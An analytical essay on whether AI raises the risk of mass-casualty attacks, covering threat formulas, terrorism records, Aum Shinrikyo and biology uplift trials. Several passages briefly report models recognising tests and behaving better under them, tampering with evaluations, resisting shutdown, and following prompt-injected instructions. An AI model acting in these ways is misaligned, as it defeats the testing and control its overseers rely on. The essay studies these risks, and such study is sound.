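Even in Singer's short formula, the correlation between capability and intent can make a large difference. Imagine 1,000 people, of whom 100 want to commit a massacre and 100 know how. Multiplying the proportions gives 1%, or ten people with both the wish and the knowledge. But if the same 100 people have both, the true number is 100, and if the two groups don't overlap, it is zero. People who spend the years it takes to learn to grow dangerous viruses may be less likely than others to want a massacre. An AI that taught the skill to anyone who asked would weaken that link between skill and intent, and the number of people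 with both could rise a great deal while the number of malicious people stayed the same.

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, show how an attacker can adapt to experts' risk estimates and make them wrong. In their simplest example, experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood. The attacker learns of the ranking, avoids the top two because the defenders will be ready for them, avoids the bottom two because they probably won't work, and carries out the third. The top two attacks now have no chance of happening because the experts ranked them as most likely.

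In a longer example, an attacker can afford only one of two attacks. Attack A has a 30% chance of working and attack B a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people if it worked. The defender can cut the deaths from one attack to 100,000, or spread the same money over both and cut the deaths from each to 200,000. The defender expects B because it is more likely to work. If that is right, defending only against B would save 540,000 lives on average (60% of 900,000), compared with 480,000 for spreading the money.

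But if the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work, they will switch to A the four times in ten that it won't. Defending only against B still saves 540,000 lives, but spreading the money now saves 576,000 because it also helps when the attacker switches. A defender who relied on the first calculation would therefore make the wrong choice.

Barry Ezell, whose work Brown and Cox were criticising, objected that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples don't show how to analyse real terrorism. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, Brown and Cox (2011) replied that analysts cannot consider what terrorists know if the terrorists know more than they do, and that one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. They are right about the logic, but while a counterexample proves that the formula can mislead, it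 doesn't show how often it does.

The National Research Council took a middle position. It accepted dividing the problem into threat, vulnerability and consequence, but found multiplying them inadequate for calculating terrorism risk. It judged the department's models for floods, earthquakes and hurricanes, which also multiply the three, to be near the state of the art. The difference is that terrorists, unlike natural hazards, can look for the weakest point to attack. The Federation of American Scientists accepts the criticism and offers its formulas as rules of thumb.

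### Why planners watch capability

Military planners often give capability more weight than intent, because tanks are easier to count and take years to build, whereas a government's intentions can change overnight with a coup. RAND considers threat probably the most uncertain of the three factors, because it depends on terrorists' goals, motives and capabilities, and experts frequently disagree about these. It therefore favours policies that work tolerably well across many possible futures. It compares this approach to the "capabilities-based planning" that the US Department of Defense adopted because it could not be sure what threats it would face. The National Research Council reports that the Federal Emergency Management Agency similarly halved the weight on threat for some of its security grants, from 0.20 to 0.10, so that the rankings would depend less on assumptions about future attacks.

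Governments do not always follow this advice when they judge one another. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Yarhi-Milo, 2013) draws on more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to study three cases: British views of Nazi Germany before the Second World War, and American views of the Soviet Union during Carter's presidency and Reagan's second term. According to one theory Yarhi-Milo tested, observers learn about a state's intentions from its costly actions, such as pulling out of a foreign war, because a state with hostile plans would be less willing to take them. According to another, they learn from changes in a rival's weapons.

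The records better fitted a third theory, in which attention is selective. Political leaders relied on their existing beliefs and on vivid impressions, especially from meeting their opponents in person. Intelligence agencies relied on inventories of weapons, which they are organised to collect. Yarhi-Milo did not ask which of them judged correctly, so her study is not evidence that counting weapons gives better answers. It does suggest that people could easily misjudge an AI's intentions by relying on vivid impressions from talking to it, since an AI can easily seem friendly whatever its intentions.

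Capability alone does not determine how serious a threat is. Britain's nuclear submarines could kill millions of Americans, yet the United States counts Britain as an ally because it is confident that Britain does not intend to attack. AI capability is also harder to measure than the size of a tank force. The Federation of American Scientists points out that outsiders can seldom check what an AI system can do, and that states and companies have reasons both to exaggerate and to hide their systems' abilities.

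### Capability plus human malice

An AI with no malicious intent can still add to a threat if the person using it wants to kill. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 people want to commit a massacre with a weapon that is hard to make. One in 1,000 is competent to do it, and the police miss one in ten of the competent ones. The expected number of successful attacks is 1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/10, or 0.1. If AI raises competence to one in 100 without making anyone more malicious, the expected number rises to 1. If the attackers act independently, the chance of at least one success rises from about 10% to about 63%.

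| Invented case | Would-be attackers | Competent | Undetected | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 0.1 |
| AI raises competence | 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | 1 |
| Ten times as many attackers | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 1 |
| AI raises competence, police improve | 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 0.1 |
| AI raises competence and helps attackers hide | 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 5 | 2 |

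A tenfold rise in competence does as much harm as a tenfold rise in the number of people who want a massacre. To offset the rise in competence, the police would have to miss only one competent attacker in 100. The last two rows allow for Cox's objection that the factors affect each other. AI might teach people to avoid detection as well as to build the weapon, or it might make them easier to catch, since a company can search its records for users who ask about massacres.

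When an attack takes several skills, a person's chance of being able to carry it out is the product of their chances of having each skill. Suppose an attacker must obtain materials, make the weapon and deliver it, and one person in ten can do each, independently of the others. Then one in 1,000 can do all three. An AI that enabled everyone to make the weapon would raise that to one in 100 without helping with the other two steps. If nobody could obtain the materials, the same AI would make no difference.

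These sums support an argument that holds even if Searle is right about minds. Some people want to kill on a vast scale. If AI gives enough of them the means, and defences do not improve to match, a catastrophe becomes likely without any machine wanting anything. The sceptic is left to dispute step 3, the claim that AI makes the means easier to get.

A sceptic can still dispute the numbers. AI could add few competent attackers if they were already common, though they seem to be scarce. It would also add few if it gave amateurs little help. The harm also depends on the weapon. Ten times as many competent knife attackers would be terrible, but not a catastrophe in the sense used here. Even one successful attack with a weapon that kills millions would fall far short of extinction.

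### When nobody means any harm

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that companies give AI agents a million tasks, and that each task carries a 1 in 100,000 chance that the agent does something serious that nobody authorised, such as deleting a hospital's records. If neither the users nor the agents intend any harm, Singer's formula gives a threat of zero, even though the expected number of such acts is ten.

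The arithmetic of the formula is fine, but it covers only harm that somebody intends. Harm that nobody intends needs a term of its own:

Expected harm = (expected attacks × average harm per attack) + (tasks × chance of a serious unintended act × average harm per act)

The terms are added because either source can do damage without the other. The expected attacks include only successful ones, so they already account for vulnerability. Safety engineers have always worked with something like the second term, which measures what the DHS glossary calls an "accidental hazard", a source of harm that comes from negligence, error or unintended failure, such as a chemical tank with no barrier around it.

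Expected harm depends on how many people each event kills as well as how often it happens, so the ten unauthorised acts are not necessarily a hundred times worse than the 0.1 massacres. If a massacre kills 10,000 people and one in every hundred unauthorised acts kills one person, the expected deaths are 1,000 from massacres and 0.1 from unauthorised acts.

It is less clear whether an AI agent is more like the river, which doesn't adapt to defences, or the burglar, who does. If its unauthorised acts are slips, testers can run it many times and estimate how often they occur, much as engineers do with floods. But the Federation of American Scientists notes that some models recognise when they are being tested. If such a model behaves better under test, its measured rate will be too low, and the defenders will be in the same position as the experts whose ranking the attacker had read. The right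 method therefore depends on whether the source of harm has intent in the functional sense. Statistics can predict harm from a source that doesn't steer towards an outcome, but one that does may find a way around the defences. The DHS glossary reserves the term "adaptive risk" for threats that people cause on purpose, so it has no entry for a machine that adapts.

### Intent in a sentence

People usually take months or years to come to want a massacre, and friends or police sometimes notice. If its safeguards fail, an AI agent can acquire a harmful goal as quickly as a user can type one. An outsider can also supply the goal through prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page. The agent may follow them as if its user had given them, so it can do harm even when the user has good intentions.

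Among a thousand human attackers, some will lose their nerve or talk to the police, but a thousand copies of a model share whatever goals its training gave it. If the 1 in 100,000 in the million-task example is the chance that the model has a hidden flaw that makes every copy misbehave at once, the expected number of harmful acts is still ten. But instead of about ten scattered incidents, there will almost certainly be none, with a very small chance of a million together. A hospital can recover from one rogue agent by switching to another, but not if the replacement has the same flaw.

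Developers can also change a model's goals by retraining it and then send the new version to every user, whereas a general can't change an army's goals this way. This helps if the developer notices a bad goal and still controls the copies. But anyone who has obtained a copy of the model can also retrain it, perhaps to stop it from refusing dangerous requests.

Intentions can change faster than weapons, and this old reason for monitoring capability applies even more strongly to AI. A test that finds no harmful goals in a model is evidence about the version tested, under the instructions used in the test. If the model can help build a weapon, it may still be able to do so next week with a new user and different training.

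### Who is the threat actor?

The Federation of American Scientists describes two views of where the intent in its formula comes from. On the "normal technology" view, AI is powerful but comparable to electricity or steam, and the threat still comes from a person or state, whose capabilities AI multiplies. The report's survey of military and criminal uses mostly supports this view, since it finds that AI strengthens existing means of coercion more than it creates new forms of violence.

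Supporters of the "autonomous power" view think a sufficiently advanced system could itself become a threat actor. They expect systems with very different goals to adopt similar intermediate aims, such as the self-protection and resource-gathering that Russell described. By May 2026 researchers had shown models in controlled tests pursuing broad goals by harmful means, such as tampering with the conditions of an evaluation or resisting shutdown. Critics answered that many of the tests were artificial and that some encouraged the behaviour. They wanted researchers to distinguish evidence that a model can act this way from evidence that it is likely to do so unprompted.

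That distinction matters for estimating how often such behaviour will occur, but it does not show that a system can never be a threat actor. Greater capability would not by itself give a system harmful goals, as the Federation of American Scientists acknowledges, but it would make any harmful goal more dangerous. The report adds that weak oversight of a powerful system starts as a vulnerability and produces a threat if the system escapes control.

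The two views can apply to different cases. If the police arrest a man who is asking a chatbot how to make a poison, the plot ends, so he was the threat actor. If they arrest the maker of an agent that is attacking hospital computers, the attack continues until somebody finds the agent and stops it. Until then, the hospitals have to predict what the agent will do next, and questioning its maker may not help.

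## How easy is mass harm by conventional means?

According to step 3 of the sceptic's argument, anyone who wants to cause mass harm has easier means than AI. This is plainly true for small attacks. The person who sent an AI agent to attack hospital computers, for example, could have hired a lorry and driven it into one of the hospitals without any help from AI. The claim becomes less obvious as the number of intended victims grows.

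### What attackers use

The longest detailed record of terrorist attacks is the Global Terrorism Database, maintained by START, a research consortium at the University of Maryland. Our World in Data's *The Global Terrorism Database* gives the database's definition of a terrorist attack, which is roughly the threat or use of violence to reach a political, economic, religious or social goal through intimidation. The database therefore leaves out most school shootings. It also leaves out violence by governments.

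Attackers used explosives in 49% of the 168,003 attacks recorded between 1970 and 2019, and guns in 27%. The attacks killed about two people each on average, but many killed nobody and a few killed hundreds.

Guns kill more reliably than other means of attack. START found that 40.2% of attacks involving firearms in the United States from 1970 to 2014 killed somebody, compared with 4.3% of other attacks. Part of the gap comes from the attackers' intentions, since arsonists and bombers often mean only to destroy property, while people who bring a gun usually mean to shoot someone.

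The deadliest attacks look very different from the usual ones.

| Means | Usual toll | Deadliest single attack | Who can use it | What limits the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guns | A few deaths | 69 by one gunman (Utøya, Norway, 2011) | Many millions of people | Victims flee and police arrive |
| Vehicles | A few deaths or none | 86 (Nice, 2016) | Almost any driver | Barriers, and the vehicle soon stops |
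| Explosives | Often none | Nearly 600 (Mogadishu, 2017) | Some individuals, and organised groups for the largest bombs | Controls on ingredients, tip-offs |
| Chemical weapons | Few or none outside war | Up to 5,000 (Halabja, Iraq, 1988) | States, and very few groups | Skill, equipment and delivery |
| Biological weapons | Usually none outside war | Unclear (Japan's army killed unknown numbers in wartime China) | States, and a few specialists | Rare practical skill |
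| Nuclear weapons | Tens of thousands, in the two attacks so far | About 140,000 (Hiroshima, 1945) | Nine states | Material that is very hard to produce |

Saddam Hussein's air force carried out the Halabja attack. Chemical and biological attacks by anyone other than a government have been much rarer. The deadliest biological attack by an individual in recent decades, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people in the United States. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at an Army biodefence laboratory, who had training that almost everybody lacks.

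The attacks of 11 September 2001 fit none of the rows well. Nineteen hijackers armed with small blades used four airliners as weapons and killed nearly 3,000 people, the most that terrorists have killed in a day. They needed flying lessons, money and years of planning, but no exotic technology. The attacks immediately made the method much harder to repeat, because airlines fitted stronger cockpit doors and passengers stopped assuming that a hijacker planned to land the plane.

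### Why the easy means kill few people

Simple weapons can kill on an enormous scale, but only when a great many people take part. A lone gunman kills people one at a time and has perhaps minutes before someone intervenes. In Rwanda in 1994, killers armed largely with machetes and guns murdered at least half a million people in about a hundred days. They managed it because officials organised the killing, radio stations encouraged it and a very large number of ordinary people joined in.

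Without a government's protection, each additional accomplice makes a plot more likely to be exposed. Suppose each one has a 5% chance (an invented figure) of giving it away by boasting, losing their nerve or talking to an informer. A plot with 20 accomplices then has about a 36% chance of staying secret (0.95^20), and one with 100 has less than a 1% chance. The Rwandan killers didn't face this risk, because the authorities were on their side.

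An attacker who wants to kill thousands of people without many helpers needs a more powerful weapon, which generally takes longer to make. The extra time gives the police longer to uncover the plot and the plotters more chances to make a mistake.

In the 1990s a religious group in Japan spent years trying to make such weapons. It had plenty of money but not enough of the right skills.

### Aum Shinrikyo

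Aum Shinrikyo began in the mid-1980s as a yoga studio in Tokyo run by Shoko Asahara, a partly blind acupuncturist. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan and many more in Russia. One estimate puts its wealth at $1.5 billion. Richard Danzig, Secretary of the US Navy under President Clinton, told VICE that after the attacks of September 2001 people were arguing hypothetically about whether terrorists could build weapons of mass destruction, although Aum had already tried. In 2008 he went to Japan to interview its imprisoned members, some of them on death row. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), a study published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, draws on these interviews to explain how the cult tried to make its weapons and where it ran into difficulty.

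Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* summarises the study, whose early stages he discloses he worked on, and adds some history. Asahara at first predicted an apocalypse that he and his followers might avert. Later he taught that it was inevitable and that only they would survive, and finally that they should bring it about. The turning point seems to have been the 1990 parliamentary election, in which Aum spent millions of dollars and won almost no votes.

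By then its leaders had already strangled a member who wanted to leave, and then murdered a lawyer who represented members' families, along with his wife and baby son. About a dozen people in the inner circle carried out most of the crimes. Each crime made it harder for them to leave, since they could no longer go to the police without confessing.

The cult's plans for larger weapons mixed science and fantasy. Members travelled to Serbia to search Nikola Tesla's papers for an earthquake machine, and the cult bought a Russian military helicopter and land in Australia where it hoped to find uranium. Its biological programme was more serious. It began with botulinum toxin, an extremely strong poison that certain bacteria make, because Asahara had asked his followers what the strongest poison was.

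Danzig and colleagues estimate that Aum produced about 450 tonnes of liquid that was supposed to contain the toxin. In 1990 members sprayed it from trucks near two American naval bases, Narita airport, the parliament, the Imperial Palace and the headquarters of a rival religion, but nobody fell ill. One member slipped into a tank of the liquid and nearly drowned, but showed no symptoms of poisoning.

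In 1993 Aum tried anthrax, spraying a liquid from the roof of one of its buildings in a residential part of Tokyo. Neighbours complained about the smell and police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack two years later. They contained a strain that veterinarians use in vaccines. Bleek thinks both failures most likely happened because Aum never had bacteria capable of hurting anyone, and that even with such bacteria it would probably have failed at a later stage.

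Aum could not solve this problem with money, because its leaders gave the work only to people they trusted, and those people had the wrong skills. The head of the programme had studied viruses, but both of its weapons depended on bacteria. Danzig said at the study's launch that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas a trained chemist can work from instructions (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). The leaders also exaggerated their progress to please Asahara, so he had little idea how badly the work was going.

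The chemical programme did kill people. In June 1994 members released sarin, a nerve agent, in the city of Matsumoto, killing eight people and injuring about 140, according to *Other Violent Incidents* by Japan's Ministry of Justice. On 20 March 1995 they released it during the morning rush hour on three Tokyo subway lines that meet beneath the government district. The ministry counts 13 dead and more than 5,800 injured. A fourteenth victim died in 2020 after years of severe illness (ABC News, *30 years after deadly Tokyo subway gassing*), and *Tokyo Sarin Attack Victims Remembered on 31st Anniversary*, from Jiji Press, gives a toll of 14 dead and more than 6,000 injured.

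The subway attack could have been much worse. Aum had built a plant to make sarin in large quantities but had shut it after an accident the previous summer. Its leaders then learned that a police raid was coming and, according to Danzig and colleagues, rushed out an attack far weaker than the one they had hoped to make. The police raided two days later.

The police therefore saved many lives, though largely by accident. Their pursuit of the cult was "remarkably lax", according to the study, and a lawyer for the survivors told ABC News that a competent investigation of Aum's earlier crimes would have prevented the attack. Yet fear of the police disrupted Aum for years. Its leaders dismantled their biological and chemical facilities in 1990 because they mistook three arrests over a land deal for the start of a raid. They also avoided ordering bacteria from the collections that supply laboratories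 because investigators might have traced the order.

### What Aum does for the sceptic's case

A sceptic can fairly say that Aum would have killed more people with ordinary weapons. Its two sarin attacks killed 22 people. Anders Breivik, working alone in Norway in 2011, killed 77 in an afternoon with a bomb and guns. Breivik had also written in favour of using anthrax, as Bleek points out, but nobody has found evidence that he got any. He used the weapons he could get, as we would expect from step 3.

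Asahara seems to have adopted a view like the sceptic's. After his biological attacks failed, he decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

But Aum is also a problem for step 3, because the cult had easier means and kept returning to harder ones. It was making parts for 1,000 automatic rifles, and its inner circle could probably have killed more people with a few dozen of them than it did with sarin. But the cult wanted a weapon that would help to end the world, which rifles would not do. An attacker who wants a particular kind of harm will not necessarily choose the easiest means.

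It is also unclear how much of the failure was due to the difficulty of the weapons and how much to Aum itself. Bleek judges that bungling mattered about as much as the inherent difficulty, so a more competent group might get further. One case this strange cannot settle the question, and the anthrax letters are the only other known attempt by anyone outside a government to make and spread a biological weapon of this kind. Danzig compared the situation to Russian roulette, with cult after cult following bizarre ideas that come to nothing until "one of those chambers turns out to be loaded".

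### Why so few people try

After the subway attack, several prominent Americans predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon within five or ten years, but this has still not happened. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019), written about a quarter of a century after Aum was active, names the political scientist Graham Allison as the most notorious of these forecasters.

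This is strong evidence that the forecasters were wrong, but weaker evidence that the danger is small. If such an attack had a 10% chance of happening each year, the chance of thirty years without one would be only about 4%. If it had a 2% chance each year, thirty years without one would be more likely than not. A 2% yearly chance would still be a serious danger if the attack might kill a million people.

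Mass attacks have been rare partly because most violent groups have goals other than killing as many people as possible. *The Aftermath of Aum Shinrikyo* suggests that a group hoping to grow might worry about putting off recruits, especially the scientists it would need, and about giving the government a stronger reason to destroy it. Later groups had good reason to fear the government's response, since Japanese police arrested about 400 members of Aum, and the state hanged Asahara and twelve of his followers in 2018.

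Deterrence of this kind works less well on individuals. A suicide bomber has already accepted death, the worst punishment a court could impose. But many people who would die for a cause want it to outlive them, so they have a reason to avoid a contagious disease, which, unlike a bomb, would spread to their own families and supporters.

Others would accept or even want that outcome. The philosopher Émile Torres calls people who would wipe out humanity if they could "omnicidal agents". Torres's candidates include apocalyptic believers, some radical environmentalists, people who think that ending all life is the only way to end suffering, and individuals with a private hatred of humanity. Eric Harris, one of the two teenagers who carried out the Columbine school shooting in 1999, wrote in his journal that no one should survive.

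Harris wanted to kill everyone, but he had only guns and some home-made bombs, most of which failed. He and his accomplice murdered 13 people at the school. People with omnicidal intent have so far been rare, and nearly all of them have been far too weak to carry it out.

Pressing a button is also much easier than building a powerful weapon. Someone who would press the button on a bad day might not keep wanting to do harm through the years of work the weapon takes, so the number of people who would press it (which nobody knows) is an upper limit on the number who would do the work. Aum did keep working for years, but it was not strictly omnicidal, because its members expected to survive.

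### What if nuclear weapons were easy to make?

If a lack of skill and materials holds such people back, a technology that needed neither would be a disaster. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom asks what would have happened if a nuclear bomb had required only a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. A real one requires several kilograms of material that is very difficult and expensive to produce. This emerged only after the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933.

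Szilard would have tried to keep the discovery secret, but he could hardly have persuaded other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why. A government that believed him might have banned nuclear physics, but expelled students would have wondered why, and some would have guessed correctly. The government could not have banned metal, so sooner or later any inventive science student could have destroyed a city. Bostrom thinks that many cities would have been destroyed.

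Bostrom's argument depends more on how many people are able to cause mass harm than on how wicked any of them are. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that one person in a million would blow up a city given the chance. The expected number of lost cities is then 0.001 if 1,000 people know how, and 100 if 100 million people do. Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for the people who would do such things even if they suffered greatly for it, and he thinks that any large population contains some.

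The easier a weapon is to make, the less powerful it has to be to threaten civilisation. In one of Bostrom's hypothetical scenarios, five moderately skilled people need a year to make one small nuclear bomb. Most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could instead make a disease that killed billions from a single release, he expects civilisation would fall within a few years, because only one group would have to succeed.

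From this he draws the hypothesis of his title, that at some level of technology the devastation of civilisation becomes extremely likely unless societies police themselves and govern the world far more thoroughly than they do now. By devastation he means anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a comparably severe economic collapse. He thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, but does not claim to know that it is true.

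In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts the claim, made by some people in the technology world, that small groups are finding it ever easier to cause mass destruction. He also objects to strong government as the remedy. It has well-known drawbacks as well as benefits, and he wants anyone who looks for new benefits to look equally hard for new drawbacks. Those drawbacks could be grave in this case, since Bostrom's remedy for the worst inventions is constant surveillance of everyone, which would be extremely useful to a tyrant.

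Hanson may be right to object to the proposed remedy even if the danger is real. His doubt about the trend matters more here, and the past thirty years support it, but they cannot settle the question. Before Szilard's walk, nobody could have learned from the history of explosives how hard a nuclear bomb would be to build, because that depended on physics nobody had yet worked out. The thought experiment shows that much of our safety has come from the difficulty of making weapons, but it gives no reason to think that any particular invention, including AI, will remove that difficulty.

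### What governments can already do

States can do what Aum could not, and they developed the worst weapons in the world without AI. They had about 70,000 nuclear warheads at the peak in 1986, by Bostrom's count, and still have around 12,000, enough to kill hundreds of millions of people. They can also kill on a vast scale without nuclear weapons. On one night in March 1945, American bombers killed about 100,000 people in Tokyo with incendiary bombs.

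Fear of retaliation has restrained governments, and that fear depends on technology too. During the Cold War each side hid missiles in submarines, so neither could hope to destroy the other's weapons in a surprise attack. Bostrom imagines a world in which submarines were easy to find and whoever struck first would escape almost unharmed. The bombs in that world are no deadlier than ours, but each side is much more likely to use them, if only out of fear that the other will strike first.

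Today only the leaders of nine states can order the deaths of millions, and for them step 3 is true at every scale. It is also true for someone who wants to murder the people in one building. But for someone outside government who wants to kill millions, step 3 compares AI with a means they do not have. A rifle is easier to get than a pandemic virus, even with a chatbot's help, but it cannot kill millions as the virus could.

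## How much does AI help a person who wants to cause mass harm?

People outside government who want to kill millions usually lack the skill, the materials or the helpers. AI can't provide a laboratory, but it might supply some of the skill. Researchers call this help "uplift", meaning how much more a person can do with AI than with the other resources available to them. Measuring uplift is a fairer test of step 3 than comparing a chatbot with a rifle, because the sceptic's conclusion is about what AI adds.

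### Compared with what?

Researchers usually measure uplift by randomly assigning people to two groups and giving everyone the same task. One group may use AI and the internet, and the other only the internet.

How much AI appears to help can depend on what it is compared with. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1% of beginners can do some laboratory job with no help, 10% can do it with the internet, 15% with the internet and an AI, and 60% with an experienced colleague beside them. The internet and AI together multiply the success rate by fifteen compared with no help, but adding the AI to the internet multiplies it by only one and a half, and the colleague helps far more. For a lone attacker, who already has the internet, the right comparison is with the internet alone. A state weapons laboratory also has experienced colleagues, so the useful comparison there is between experts with AI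 and experts without it.

Researchers also have to decide whether to leave a model's safeguards on. Tests with the safeguards on measure how much help an ordinary customer would get. Switching them off gives a result closer to the worst case, because it measures the help available to someone who has bypassed them.

Researchers also have to choose which task to test. Experts can grade a written plan in an afternoon, but someone who writes a good plan may still be unable to make the weapon. Laboratory work is a more realistic test, but it is slow and expensive, and participants have to practise on something harmless.

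### Plans on paper

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes one of the first such studies, run by RAND. RAND recruited 15 groups of three people to play attackers. According to AI CERTs, a training company, each group had up to 80 hours to plan a biological attack in one of four imaginary scenarios. Some groups had only the internet, and others also had one of two chatbots. Judges scored the plans for feasibility on a nine-point scale, and the groups with chatbots scored 0.22 points lower on average. RAND concluded that the language models of the time "did not measurably change the risk".

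At about the same time, OpenAI tested how much GPT-4 helped 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Accuracy rose by about 0.9 points out of ten among the biologists and 0.25 among the students, but neither gain was statistically significant. OpenAI gave its participants a version of the model that would answer dangerous questions, whereas some of RAND's participants spent their time arguing with a chatbot that refused to.

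Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned against treating either result as conclusive. A study like RAND's, with only 15 groups, can detect little except a very large effect. Both studies are also out of date, since they tested models from 2023.

By May 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, was less confident. Its *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, a safety report published with the model, covers trials in which people tried to work out how to acquire a biological weapon. Anthropic could not rule out that the model helped enough to require stricter safeguards under the company's own rules, so it released the model with those safeguards.

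Models have since become much more helpful with written biology. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* ("in silico" means on a computer), Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave beginners several sets of hard biology questions. Accuracy was about 5% for beginners with only the internet and just over 17% for those with AI, roughly three and a half times as high. They report the difference as 4.16 times, but that is a ratio of odds, which slightly overstates the improvement in accuracy. On a test of practical virology, beginners scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, and beginners with AI beat experts on some of the tests.

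Anthropic's later trials gave longer tasks to people with more expertise. In April 2026 it reported on Claude Mythos Preview, a model it judged too capable at hacking for general release. *Section 2*, a published summary of the model's system card, describes a trial in which biologists wrote out a virology procedure. Those without AI earned an average of 27% of the available marks, and those using the new model as an agent earned 68%. Even so, procedures written with the model contained an average of 4.3 critical failures, down from 6.6 with an earlier Claude model. If one critical failure is enough to ruin the work, as the name suggests, a procedure with a much better score may still fail. In a companion trial about catastrophic attacks, no participant produced a plan that expert graders thought fully workable. *CB Threat Models* lists the model's weaknesses, including a tendency toward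 needlessly complicated designs.

Anthropic repeated the exercise with teams of experts for Claude Mythos 5.2, which it launched on 9 November 2026. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the findings. The teams had 16 hours. In a scenario about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in that time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with a model from September. But no team has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was good at reviewing literature and at computation, but bad at telling which technical details mattered or whether an idea was new.

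The estimate of 15 days comes from graders' opinions, since no team did the same work without AI. The model probably does save experts a great deal of time, but it is harder to tell from a trial of this design whether it lets them do anything they could not otherwise have done.

### Beginners in a laboratory

Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, tested whether help from a large language model makes novices better at laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, spent up to eight weeks on five tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless.

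The organisers told participants the goal of each task but not how to reach it. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, chose their own materials from a list that included useless ones, and could try as often as they liked. Of the 153 participants, 77 had AI as well as the internet. They could use the best models that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI then offered, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with the filters for dangerous questions switched off.

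Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three central tasks. The comparison is weak because almost everyone failed. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. They calculate that with rates this low, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The smaller measures mostly favoured AI. In the AI group, 69% kept human cells alive and growing, compared with 55% of the others, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After the trial, the researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range is consistent with AI having made no difference or even having reduced success, but it makes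 a fivefold gain from the models of mid-2025 very unlikely.

Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot. Over the weeks, the people with AI came to see it as less helpful, while the people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

This was surprising because one of the models in the trial, o3, had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners, unlike experts, often don't know which questions to ask and can't spot a wrong answer.

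Rodriguez, Mak and Admans gave a new explanation for the beginners' results in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026). For some months, the natural explanation had been that the beginners had the knowledge but lacked the manual skill. With colleagues at RAND and SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risk, the three went back to the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. They concentrated on a task that begins with choosing the right pieces of DNA from a collection, which takes no manual skill.

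Only 29 people in the AI group used a combination of pieces and a method that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) finished the task. The original analysis had counted 56 people as choosing correctly, which gave a completion rate of 21% and suggested that the problem was in the lab work. But many of those 56 had ordered several pieces, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones.

That figure may be too high for beginners in general, because people who chose correctly despite bad advice may also have been better at laboratory work. Still, the models often gave wrong answers to a question that could be answered on a computer, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes. A repeat of the trial today might well find more uplift, though how much more is a guess.

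### Is hands-on skill the bottleneck?

The sceptic's best reply to the test scores is that making a biological weapon takes more than answering questions correctly. It also takes practical skills, such as recognising an unhealthy culture, which people generally learn by working beside someone experienced. They also need materials that suppliers may refuse to sell them, somewhere to work, and a way to keep the project secret for months. Aum Shinrikyo had money and buildings but still failed to make an effective biological weapon.

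Active Site's trial supports part of this more strongly than its headline result suggests, because the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials. The participants also didn't have to combine their results into one continuous project or hide from the police.

However, more than half of the people with only the internet managed to grow cells, which Hong and colleagues say challenges the belief that beginners need personal instruction to learn such a task. This finding supports the view that hands-on skill is an overrated barrier, but it gives little support to the claim that AI removes the barrier, since a search engine and some videos were enough.

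People who worry about AI reply that it can act as a coach. Unlike a textbook, a model can try to work out from a photograph why an experiment failed, at any hour and as many times as the user asks. In the trial, this kind of help seems to have made it easier for people to start tasks and get further before they got stuck. Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded a picture, so they didn't get all the help available. The models' advice was often wrong in 2025, and the argument gets stronger as the advice becomes more accurate.

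Coaching also matters because, if millions of people have access, even a small improvement for each beginner could produce several more capable attackers. But uplift on one step does not carry over fully to the whole attack. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that if a future trial like Active Site's found a fivefold uplift, an outbreak caused by people would be about twice as likely. They evidently expected the other obstacles to offset most of the gain, though doubling the chance of a pandemic would still be very bad.

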